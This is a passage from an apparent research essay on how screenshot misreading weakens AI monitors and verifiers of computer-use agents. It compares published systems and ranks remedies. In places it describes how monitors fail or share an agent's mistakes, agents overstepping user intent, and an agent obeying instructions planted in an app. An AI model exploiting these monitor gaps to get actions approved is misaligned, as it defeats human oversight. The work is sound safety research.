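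The count by Lin and colleagues gives the tightest limit on the rate of binding errors. GLM-4.5V-106B made 16 visual errors in 272 verdicts, so it reached the wrong verdict by misreading a screen in about 5.9 percent of runs. If all 16 were binding errors, and the nine action errors were too, the total would be 25, or 9.2 percent. The true figure must be lower, because the strike-through case is one of the 16 and was not a binding error. It could be zero, since none of the errors the researchers describe is clearly a binding error.

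The data give only a looser limit for Claude Opus 4.8. It was wrong on 10.3 percent of all runs and 30.3 percent of the hard ones, so binding errors can't account for more than those percentages. If 30 percent of its errors were visual, as with the older judge, misreading would explain wrong verdicts in about 3 percent of all runs. *OSReward* doesn't show that the 30 percent figure applies to Opus 4.8, and a model that reasons better might make fewer errors overall, with a larger share of them visual.

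These limits apply only to binding errors that changed a verdict. Most rows in a listing share the same status, as in the earlier example of 20 services, so a judge could misbind far more often than one would infer from its wrong verdicts. The errors would affect the verdict only on runs where the one unusual row decides the outcome.

Binding errors could be exposed by testing a judge on pairs of runs, one successful and one not, whose final screenshots contain the same names and status words and differ only in which row says "failed". If the judge could transcribe both screens correctly but gave both runs the same verdict, the problem would not be text recognition. Asking it to state the mailer's status before giving a verdict would show whether it had made a binding error or reasoned badly.

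## What misreading costs a monitor of agent actions

A model's accuracy as a judge doesn't carry over to its use as a monitor. About half of the runs in the judge benchmarks had failed, whereas a working agent seldom does harm. A judge also sees how a run ended, while a monitor may have to decide before a click takes effect. Finally, the task narrows what a judge has to check. If the task was to restart the mailer, the judge can check the mailer's row, but a monitor also has to notice if the agent stopped backup along the way, which the instruction never mentioned.

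### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful steps but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. The monitor raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8 percent of its alarms are real. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in *OSReward*, wrongly rejected about 9 percent of successful runs. At that false-alarm rate, about 1 percent of the monitor's alarms would be real.

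Now suppose the original monitor also misreads 2 percent of screens, and every misreading reverses its verdict:

harmful steps caught = 10 × (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 8.8

false alarms = 9,990 × (0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 296

The monitor catches almost as many harmful steps as before, but only 2.9 percent of its alarms are real. Misreading 2 percent of steps barely affects detection of the 10 harmful ones but adds about 200 false alarms from the nearly 10,000 harmless ones. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one in a harmless 20-step run rises from 18 to 45 percent.

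The 2 percent rate is illustrative, not measured. Assuming that every misreading reverses the verdict is also pessimistic, since most items on a screen are irrelevant to the step. If only one misreading in ten reversed the verdict, about 7 percent of the alarms would be real.

A fixed misreading rate does more damage to a monitor that is otherwise more accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, a coding agent that works largely through text commands. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check reconsiders what it blocked. The filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check changed those rates to 0.4 and 17 percent. The table applies them to the 10,000-step example.

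| Monitor | Harmful steps caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Filter and slower check | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| Filter and slower check, with 2% misreading | 8.2 | 238 | 3.3% |

Auto mode reads text, so the last row describes a hypothetical monitor that reads screenshots but is otherwise just as good. Misreading would undo much of what the slower check gains. The 17 percent comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 9 to 30 percent.

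Real harm is so rare that developers have trouble testing for it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted permissions. A separate reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied 7. Real traffic contained too few dangerous cases to measure the reviewer's catch rate, so the team used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the synthetic cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. A similar test of a screenshot monitor would need synthetic screens as crowded as real desktops, or it would understate how often the monitor misreads.

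### Judging an action before it happens

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that operate phones. The monitor screens the user's instruction once, then checks every action the agent proposes. To check an action, a model trained from Qwen3-VL-8B takes the task, the screenshot and the action, and describes in words what the next screen will show. It also labels the action safe or unsafe, and an unsafe label stops the run.

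Forecasting the next screen adds a source of error that a judge doesn't have. On yes-or-no questions about that screen, SeerGuard's model was right 76.2 percent of the time and people 83.2 percent. Even a person who reads the current screen correctly can't always tell what a tap will do.

The researchers tested the model on MobileRisk, a set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe runs. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. OS-Sentinel is an earlier system that combines Qwen3-VL with fixed rules.

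| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SeerGuard's model | 81 (79.4%) | 41 (40.2%) |
| OS-Sentinel | 83 (81.4%) | 54 (52.9%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without the extra training | 65 (63.7%) | 28 (27.5%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 (58.8%) | 24 (23.5%) |

The extra training helped Qwen3-VL-8B catch 16 more unsafe runs but also made it flag 13 more safe ones. It gained only three correct verdicts out of 204, so the training mainly made the model more likely to flag any run, safe or unsafe. A separate comparison in the paper reports 45 false alarms for the trained model instead of 41. If 1 run in 100 were unsafe, about 2 percent of the runs it flagged would be unsafe.

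A monitor can correctly flag a run as unsafe but do so too late to prevent the harm, for example three steps after a payment. Yu and colleagues scored how close the first flagged step was to the first unsafe one, from 1 for an exact match to 0 for a gap of five steps or more. SeerGuard's model averaged 0.361. If missed runs scored zero, the runs it caught averaged about 0.45, equivalent to a gap of almost three steps.

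The full system also ran alongside agents on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. The table shows each agent's rates, calculated from the paper's combined scores, without and then with SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
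| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the dangerous completions but also stopped many harmless tasks. Only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks had an openly dangerous instruction. In the other 136, the danger arose during the task, so screening the user's request could not have revealed it.

The study doesn't count misreadings separately, and its main worked example involves a different mistake. Qwen3-VL without the extra training allowed an agent to follow an instruction the agent had found in a note-taking app. The model treated someone else's text as if the user had written it, but nothing in the example suggests that it misread the words.

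### Checking what lies under the click

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail that checks the area around a proposed click instead of interpreting the whole screen. Software crops that area, and a small model compares the crop with stored pictures of permitted and restricted controls. The model also compares the agent's stated reason with stored examples. The guardrail blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. This removes one opportunity for misbinding, because the software determines which pixels the click will hit.

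The test used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, each with one correct click and three simulated wrong ones. The guardrail blocked 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct ones. With three wrong clicks for every correct one, about 96 percent of its blocks were justified. If 1 click in 100 were wrong, about 7 percent of its blocks would be justified at the same rates.

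The crop did not help when dangerous and harmless buttons looked the same. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image comparison missed every dangerous click and the text comparison caught them all. But in those scenarios the agent's reasons openly described the harmful purpose. An agent that has confused two rows would instead describe the harmless action it intended. If every service in the listing has an identical Restart button, neither the crop nor the reason will show that the agent is about to restart backup instead of the mailer.

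### When agent and monitor make the same mistake

The 2 percent example spread misreadings evenly over all steps. The monitor would miss many more harmful steps if its misreadings fell on those steps, which is likely when the agent does harm because it misread the screen. Suppose 5 of the 10 harmful steps happened because the agent misread the screen, and the monitor repeats the mistake on half of those. It then catches only 90 percent of the remaining 7.5 harmful steps, or about 6.8 instead of 9. Misreading 2.5 screens in 10,000 therefore makes it miss over two more harmful steps, compared with less than 0.2 when it misread 200 screens at random.

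Voting helps only if the readings fail separately. If a monitor reads each screen three times and goes with the majority, and each reading is independently wrong 2 percent of the time, the majority is wrong at this rate:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

In the 10,000-step example, voting across three readings brings the share of alarms that are real back up to about 7.5 percent. If all three readings repeat the same error, voting leaves the error rate at 2 percent. If half of the misreadings repeat and half are random, the rate falls only to about 1 percent. The strongest judges in *OSReward* tended to fail on the same runs, but that may be because they reason similarly rather than because they read the screen similarly.

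Liu and colleagues argue that it is circular for an agent to check its own clicks, because the same perception drives both the action and the check. They do not measure this, and a model may read the screen differently on a second look.

A monitor can also repeat an agent's error by trusting the agent's description of its action. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied critics, which are models that comment on an action before it runs. Many critics rely on the agent's statement of what it is about to click. If the agent says it will restart the mailer but its coordinates fall on backup's button, such a critic may approve the click. The researchers trained their own critic on screenshots with a mark at the exact coordinates, to make it identify the item under the mark before judging the action. They also hid the agent's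 statement in 30 percent of these examples.

Across three benchmarks, this critic raised the average success rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 41.4 to 50.4 percent and that of Qwen3-VL-32B from 31.0 to 38.3 percent. An earlier critic, GUI-Critic-R1, lowered Gemini's rate to 36.1 percent, so a poor critic can leave an agent worse off than having none. The new critic, a Qwen3-VL model, helped the Gemini agent slightly more than the Qwen agent. This may be because related models miss the same errors, or because Gemini makes better use of advice. Both gains include the effect of a running summary of earlier steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the mark.

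Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives enough data to calculate how often a monitor and people miss the same dangerous commands, although only for text commands. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, auto mode blocked 937, and both missed 110. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 100. Auto mode missed 12 percent of the commands that testers had approved and 4 percent of those they had stopped. Some commands were therefore probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous, but auto mode blocked most of the commands that testers approved.

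### What deployed monitors receive

A monitor can misread a screenshot only if it receives one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of several monitors that work mainly or entirely from text.

The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the structured requests the agent writes to run commands or use programs. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something. It also removes tool output, mainly because it may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the monitor did worse on a test of agents that overstep.

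According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex receives a compact transcript that typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. When Codex operates desktop programs through its Computer Use feature, requests for access to an app still go to the user.

| Monitor | When it acts | What it receives | Screenshots |
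|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Before an action | User's messages and tool calls | No |
| Codex Auto-review | Before an action leaves the sandbox | Transcript with tool output, and the proposed action | Not specified |
| OpenAI's monitor for long-running models | During a run | The whole trajectory so far | Not specified |
| Anthropic's computer-use summaries | After an interaction | The user's input and the model's output | Yes |

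OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's internal monitor reads the whole trajectory because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Later screenshots may expose an earlier misreading, but possibly only after the agent has taken an irreversible step.

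Anthropic's summaries are the only entry in the table that clearly includes images. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system, in which a model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries to find patterns such as spam or advertising fraud. Human raters judged 96 percent of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98 percent complete enough. A summary could pass with minor errors, so one swapped row might not have counted against it. A single misreading also matters less when the system looks for a pattern across hundreds of interactions. These ratings are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are weak evidence about current models.

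A terminal agent's tool call usually names its target. A monitor that receives "restart backup" as text doesn't need to read the name from an image, but it may still lack the evidence to tell whether backup was the right service. Auto-review can include the service listing as text, while auto mode removes it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user never identified that job. This rule can block a wrong target even when the monitor can't tell which target is right, but it will also block some correct choices.

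A click carries much less information than a command. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists tool calls such as "left_click", "type" and "screenshot". The coordinates of a click don't show whether the button belongs to backup or the mailer. Removing tool output, which works well for commands, would therefore leave a monitor unable to interpret most clicks. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that automated checks would become the default in most Claude apps, but it did not specify what those checks receive when an agent works from screenshots. Other companies' monitors for browser agents may use different inputs.

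The agent's reasoning could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But if the agent wrongly writes in its reasoning that backup has failed, a monitor needs a reliable record of backup's status to catch the mistake rather than adopt it.

### Does misreading rule out screenshot-only monitors?

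The service listing is the strongest argument against using monitors that make binding errors. Restarting backup is harmful and restarting the mailer is correct, but both take the same kind of click and differ only in the row. A monitor that can't reliably match a click to its row can't do this job, even if its average accuracy is high. If it makes errors on the same crowded screens as the agent, it will miss harmful actions as well as raise false alarms. Attackers can also exploit these errors, so tests on ordinary screens may understate the risk.

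Other errors may matter more than misreading. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. This shows that perfect reading would leave a serious problem unsolved, though not that a screenshot monitor would seldom misread, because auto mode doesn't read screenshots. SeerGuard's false alarms also seem too common for misreading alone to explain. Even a monitor that misread 2 percent of screens and raised an alarm every time would flag about 18 percent of safe ten-step runs, less than half of SeerGuard's 40 percent.

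Human testers in Anthropic's study also did poorly, catching only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If a monitor caught 89 percent and misreading then reversed 2 percent of its verdicts, it would still catch about 87 percent. However, Anthropic ran this study on its own product, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and the commands were text rather than screenshots.

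False alarms are easier to tolerate when each one leads only to a retry. After a block, Claude Code tries a safer approach, and it involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 checked actions. Adding the 2 percent misreading rate would reduce that to about 680. A repeated misreading could stop the work much sooner, because three attempts at the same correct click would produce three blocks in a row.

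Misreading is therefore a good reason to limit what monitors that use screenshots can approve, but not to reject them all. A screenshot-only monitor is useful where errors are reversible and a false alarm does little harm. It shouldn't be able to approve an irreversible action on its own when the right and wrong targets are similar rows. Text can often identify the target instead, but Vardanyan (2025) notes in *Building Browser Agents* that programs such as Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their interface as a single canvas, without exposing the individual controls as text. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, argues for enforcing safety limits in code instead of leaving them to a model's judgement. For example, a rule that a person must confirm every deletion works even if both the agent and the monitor have misread the row.

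## What reduces binding errors

A monitor can make fewer binding errors by reading the screenshot more carefully or by getting the same facts from another source. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly on judges, grounding models and document readers. Few counted binding errors separately, so any gains in accuracy may also come from fewer missed details or recognition errors.

### Pointing at one item at a time

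Treisman and Gelade proposed that people bind features by attending to one place after another. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied a similar procedure for models, called pointing, in which the model writes the coordinates of an object, describes it, and moves on to the next.

The researchers first examined Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on a single object. The centre of that attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention at a step for one object with the attention from a step for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where it came from a few attention heads that the researchers call search heads. The attention therefore helps to determine the coordinates, even though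 the developers supervised only the model's written output during training.

The replacements also showed that the model seems to track how far it has got in a fixed order. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, it continued from there and never returned to the ones it had skipped. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, it resumed where it had left off. One wrong jump ahead could therefore drop several rows from a listing without any sign in the answer.

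The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point before answering and another to answer directly. For a search task, both trained on 2,000 pictures, each showing 50 coloured letters with at most one target among them. Both were nearly perfect on new pictures with one target, but only the pointing model stayed accurate on pictures with more targets. For a counting task, both trained on pictures of 6 to 10 objects. On pictures of 11 to 15 objects, the pointing model still did well, but the direct model's accuracy fell to zero.

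These tests don't establish Haputhanthri and colleagues' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. The direct model had never seen a count above 10 in training, which could explain its score of zero. The pointing model numbers each object as it goes, so it only has to repeat the last number to give the count. A correct count suggests that it missed few objects, but it could still have described them wrongly. In the search task, every test condition they list includes at least one target. If they used no pictures without a target, a model that always answered "true" would score 100 percent, and the test could not detect the most telling binding error, which is reporting a blue H when the picture contains only blue Fs and grey Hs.

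A comparison of training formats provides better evidence. Accuracy was highest when the coordinates came immediately before each description, and lower when the description came first or when dots replaced the coordinates, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. The result fits the account by Assouel and colleagues, in which a model finds an object's position and then retrieves the features at that position.

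Pointing would need a different format for a terminal. The published examples list objects from left to right, which in a service listing would put all the names before any of the statuses. A better format would pair each name's position with that of its status, so that ordinary software could check that both are at the same height. The coordinates can still be wrong, as with the model that usually clicked one patch too low.

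Asking a model to point may not be enough either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted very badly with the same prompt before the extra training. That training used synthetic images with known positions, and the researchers doubt that this method would scale to a broad range of tasks.

### Cropping, zooming and reading aloud

A monitor that has the original screenshot can send the model a small part of it at full resolution. Under the older Claude limits, a 1456-by-819 crop from a 3840-by-2160 screenshot needs no shrinking, so its characters keep their original size. The crop also leaves out most of the other rows whose status the model could report by mistake.

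Cropping can cause binding errors too. If a crop includes the status column but not the names, the model has no way to match each status to its service. If the crop leaves out the header row, the model may mix up the columns. For a listing, a strip across the full width of the window is safer than a square around the word "failed".

Shi compared several ways of looking closer, using long documents that software had turned into small images. All of them worked from the small images, so enlarging a page could not restore lost detail, and the comparison probably understates what cropping can do on a screen. The best method was Shi's own, called ALOUD, which has the model transcribe the relevant pages before it answers:

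1. The model processes the whole document at low resolution. A small classifier uses the model's attention to choose the three or four pages most likely to contain the answer.
2. Software enlarges those pages until the letters are about 15 pixels tall, and the model transcribes them.
3. Software ranks passages of about 100 words from the transcript and keeps the best ones.
4. The model answers from those passages alone, without the images.

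The table shows how many points each method gained over shrinking the whole document evenly to take up the same space in the model's context. Each column is a different degree of compression, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered the questions in every case.

| Method | 5 times | 10 times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop where the model's attention goes (ViCrop) | 8.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Crop chosen by particular attention heads (VERA) | 12.7 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
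| Let the model request up to two enlarged pages | −0.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| ALOUD | 30.9 | 19.8 | 10.9 |

At the lowest compression, ALOUD raised accuracy from 27.7 to 54.8 percent, close to the 58.5 percent the model reached with the original text. Finding the right passages accounts for only part of the gain. The model scored 4.8 to 10.8 points lower with enlarged images of the same passages than with the transcript.

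Shi didn't count binding errors in this test, but there is reason to think transcription reduces them. In the earlier experiments on recognised text, 71 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers from images appeared word for word in its transcript. In those cases the model had usually named another item from the same passage instead of misreading the right one. Some of these answers may still be due to faulty reasoning.

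ALOUD introduces two new risks. It can miss relevant evidence, since the pages it chose included 75 percent of the relevant ones at the lowest compression and 45 percent at the highest. Its transcript also omits anything that isn't text, so it would capture little from a row of unlabelled status dots. On sharp scans of real documents, the model scored 45.6 percent using the pages and 42.7 percent using its transcript.

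Stronger models may benefit less from transcription. On 60 questions, Gemini 4 scored 79.3 percent with its own zoom tool and 81.7 percent with a transcript from Qwen3-VL-8B, a difference of one or two questions. The transcript used less than a third as many tokens as the zoom tool.

### Marks on the screenshot

In set-of-mark prompting, software draws a number on each candidate control, and the model answers with a number instead of coordinates. *GUI-Primitives* tested this on its pairs of similar controls, marking only the two controls in each pair. Without marks, most clicks had landed on neither control.

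| Model | Correct without marks | Correct with both candidates marked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

The change for Opus is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two columns also measure different tasks, because a guess between two marks is right half the time. GPT-5 clearly did better than guessing, OS-Atlas did not, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did only slightly better. On questions about position in a list, Qwen's score fell 32.4 points, from 81 percent without marks to the level of guessing with them.

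Opus scored 40 percent, below that level. Weak screen reading doesn't easily explain this, because when the screen had no marks and Opus clicked one of the candidates, it almost always chose the right one. *GUI-Primitives* suggests that Opus already does internally what the marks are meant to help with, but that should produce a high score. Answers in the wrong format, such as coordinates instead of a number, seem a more likely cause, but the published results don't confirm this.

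Even the large gain for GPT-5 is a diagnostic result, because the benchmark's answer key determined where the marks went. It shows that GPT-5 can usually choose between two controls once something else has found them. A deployed system would need a detector to mark every control on the screen, so the model would have to choose among dozens of marks instead of two. If the detector missed the right control, the model could not choose it.

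Marks can also cause binding errors. When controls are close together, their numbers can overlap, and the model may attach a number to the row above or below. A related technique is to draw a box around the evidence. In *Found but Not Read*, a study Shi cites, a crop of the evidence recovered most of the accuracy that models lost on images of text, but a box around it did not.

*GUI-Primitives* also tested two methods that leave the screenshot unchanged, both on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One prompted the model to name the spatial relation and reason about it before clicking. This raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.51). The model usually named the relation correctly and then gave the wrong coordinates.

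The other method, activation steering, changes a model's internal vectors while the model runs. The researchers calculated the average difference between the vectors for successful and failed clicks, then added it in layers 12 to 19. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.066). These results come from one small model on a test where most clicks missed both candidates. They suggest that neither method helps much with finding a control, but they provide little evidence about whether either would help a model match a status to its row.

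### Turning the screen into text

A screen parser is a model that lists every visible item with its location, type and text. If it lists "Restart" inside the same row as "backup", a monitor can read that the two belong together instead of working it out from pixels. But a monitor that receives only the list can't check whether the parser grouped them correctly.

*Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScreenParse, a dataset for training parsers. To build it, software opened web pages, took screenshots, and extracted the items and their nesting from each page's code. A vision-language model then corrected the labels and filtered out poor examples. The dataset has about 771,000 screenshots and 21 million items of 55 types, or about 27 items per screenshot.

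ScreenVLM, a model with only 316 million parameters, scored 0.592 on PageIoU, the main metric, while the much larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.294. PageIoU is the area that all the predicted boxes together share with all the true boxes, divided by the total area covered by either set.

PageIoU can't detect binding errors, since a parser that swapped the text of two boxes would get the same score. None of the other parsing scores tests whether text is in the right box either. A stricter version of PageIoU also requires the right type of item, such as a button or a link. Two larger models that Gurbuz and colleagues trained on ScreenParse scored 0.509 and 0.585 on PageIoU but only 0.174 and 0.166 on the stricter version. Much of that gap may come from mistaking one type for another, but the results show that finding boxes is far easier than describing their contents.

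ScreenVLM's training also puts extra weight on element types and locations, which makes sense for recovering a layout but not for reading status words. The model divides each side of an image into 500 steps. On a 1920-by-1080 screenshot, a vertical step is about 2 pixels, which is fine enough to separate terminal lines. On a web page 9,000 pixels long, a vertical step is 18 pixels, the height of a line of text.

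#### Accessibility trees

An accessibility tree is a text description of the items on a screen, supplied by the operating system or browser. It can give a switch's name and state in one entry, so a model doesn't have to match them by position. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested how useful such trees are on recorded web tasks. Their system, a judge, looks for its own evidence and decides a run only when that evidence is conclusive. In this test, it used a quick first verdict for the other runs.

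| Input | Accuracy | Runs settled by evidence | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

Adding trees more than doubled the share of runs the system could settle, but it didn't make the final verdicts more accurate. Using trees without images was cheaper and slightly less accurate, perhaps because some evidence was visible only in the images. The software that shortened the trees could also have removed evidence, because it dropped items with no name or recorded properties and cut names at 110 characters.

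In one of the recorded runs, the last screenshot showed cheap shoes, as the task required. The tree showed that the agent was on a search results page instead of the right category page, and that some prices were above the limit. A judge that read the screenshot perfectly could still have missed this.

An accessibility tree contains only what the program reports, so it may be nearly empty for programs that draw their interface as a single canvas. It can also be out of date. If software captures the tree just before a mailer fails and the screenshot just after, the mailer's status in the tree will still be "running". A monitor that uses the tree instead of the screenshot would then report the wrong status. Capturing both at the same moment, and capturing them again when they disagree, would reduce this risk.

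#### Text from the terminal

A terminal program holds its contents as characters, so software can copy them and the model doesn't have to read them from pixels. But as the Dwarf Fortress trial showed, the copy can lose colours, and a model may still misjudge how columns line up. Software can avoid both problems by converting each line into labelled fields, such as "service: mailer, status: failed", and writing "none" where a cell is blank.

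### Checking the machine itself

A verifier with access to the machine can check what the computer has done without relying on a screenshot. For example, it can query the mailer by name and get a result with no neighbouring rows to confuse with it.

VeriCUA works this way when the machine is available after a run. It first finds which programs, folders and databases exist, then turns the task into a list of requirements. For each requirement it chooses a check, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot, and uses the result to decide what to check next. It can read from the machine but not change it.

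The system's rules limit how far it can trust the agent. Software labels every piece of evidence as either an observation of the machine or a claim by the agent. The system can use a claim to decide where to look, but to confirm that a requirement is met, it must observe something lasting, such as a saved file. It needs evidence from two separate checks to reject. If it can do neither, it abstains.

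Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge given only the task and the final screenshot. Both used Gemini 3 Flash, and abstentions counted as rejections.

| Test environment | Screenshot judge, accuracy | VeriCUA, accuracy | Failed runs accepted by the judge | Failed runs accepted by VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
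| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

A judge limited to one screenshot is a weak baseline, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from access to the machine. A second experiment, on AndroidWorld, measured the effect of that access. VeriCUA judged 77.0 percent of runs correctly when it could only inspect the interface and 90.5 percent when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs in both cases, so the improvement came from confirming successes it had been unsure about.

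Access matters less when the verifier works from recordings. On *OSReward*, VeriCUA scored 87.2 percent and a single call to the same Gemini model scored 87.0 percent. On the hard runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4 percent and the single call 57.0 percent. But most of those runs are failures, so a stricter judge would score higher on them without seeing anything more. When the average gives equal weight to successes and failures, VeriCUA's lead shrinks from 13.4 to 3.1 points.

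Some of VeriCUA's successes involve facts that a screenshot shows poorly or not at all. In one run, the agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. The screenshot judge accepted the run, although the phone's media store listed all three videos. In another, the verifier read a playlist's order from the player's database.

#### Starting with the screenshots

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called VAGEN that starts with the evidence that is easiest to obtain, the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If these aren't enough to reach a verdict, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the live interface, only after that.

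VAGEN agreed with human verdicts on 92.9 percent of 361 desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 84.7 percent for the best judge that used only the recorded run. The researchers then tested VAGEN without some of its tools and scored the results against the benchmark's automatic checks, which gave lower figures throughout.

| Tools available to VAGEN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 83.1% |
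| No shell or Python | 82.0% |
| No use of the live interface | 79.4% |
| None of the three | 78.5% |

The live interface mattered most, so verifiers like VAGEN still have to read the pixels in whatever window they open. VAGEN's advantage is that it can choose what to look at, for example by opening the details page of a single order instead of searching a crowded list. But it can also misclick, and unlike VeriCUA, it can normally change the machine it is inspecting.

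VAGEN also depends partly on the agent's account, because a language model writes the summary from the agent's actions and stated reasons. The summary leaves out the agent's plans but keeps its descriptions of the screen. If the agent wrongly wrote that backup had failed, the summary may repeat the mistake, and VAGEN can reach a verdict at its first stage without checking. A comparison of two screenshot judges suggests that this risk depends on the agent. Adding the agent's text raised accuracy by 1.0 point on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lowered it by 1.4 points on runs by the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

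Inspecting the machine is slow. VeriCUA took about 97 seconds per run in one phone test, and VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps per desktop task, while the agent that did the task averaged 28.5. Both start after the agent has finished, so neither result shows how well the method would stop a harmful action in time.

### Ranking the remedies for a monitor

The methods below are ranked first by how little they rely on the agent's account, because a monitor that repeats the agent's mistake will approve the harm that mistake causes. They are ranked second by how little they rely on pixels. No study has compared all these methods on the same task, so the ranking doesn't reflect measured accuracy.

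| Rank | Remedy | Relies on the agent's account? | Relies on reading pixels? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query files, databases or services by name | No | No | The query looks in the wrong place |
| 2 | Read the accessibility tree | No | No | Entries are missing or out of date |
| 3 | Copy the terminal's text | Only if the agent printed it | No | Columns or colours are lost |
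| 4 | Crop, transcribe, point, parse or mark the screenshot | No | Yes | The model misreads the screen or misses part of it |
| 5 | Use a progressive verifier such as VAGEN | Partly | Partly | The summary repeats the agent's mistake |

Terminal text ranks below the accessibility tree because an agent's commands can print anything, including a false status. VAGEN ranks last despite its high accuracy, and would move up if its summary contained only the actions. Among the methods tied for fourth, cropping from the original screenshot is the easiest to recommend because it restores real detail and needs no extra training. Marks have the weakest support because the trials used the answer key to place them.

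No single source at the top of the table is enough to check a click. The service manager, the program that starts and stops services, can show whether backup is running, but not which button is at the coordinates (1500, 900). The accessibility tree can identify the button. A monitor could therefore look up the button in the tree, find that it restarts backup, and then query the service manager to check whether backup has failed. Neither step requires a model to match words across a row of pixels. If the tree has no entry for the button, the monitor has to use the screenshot.
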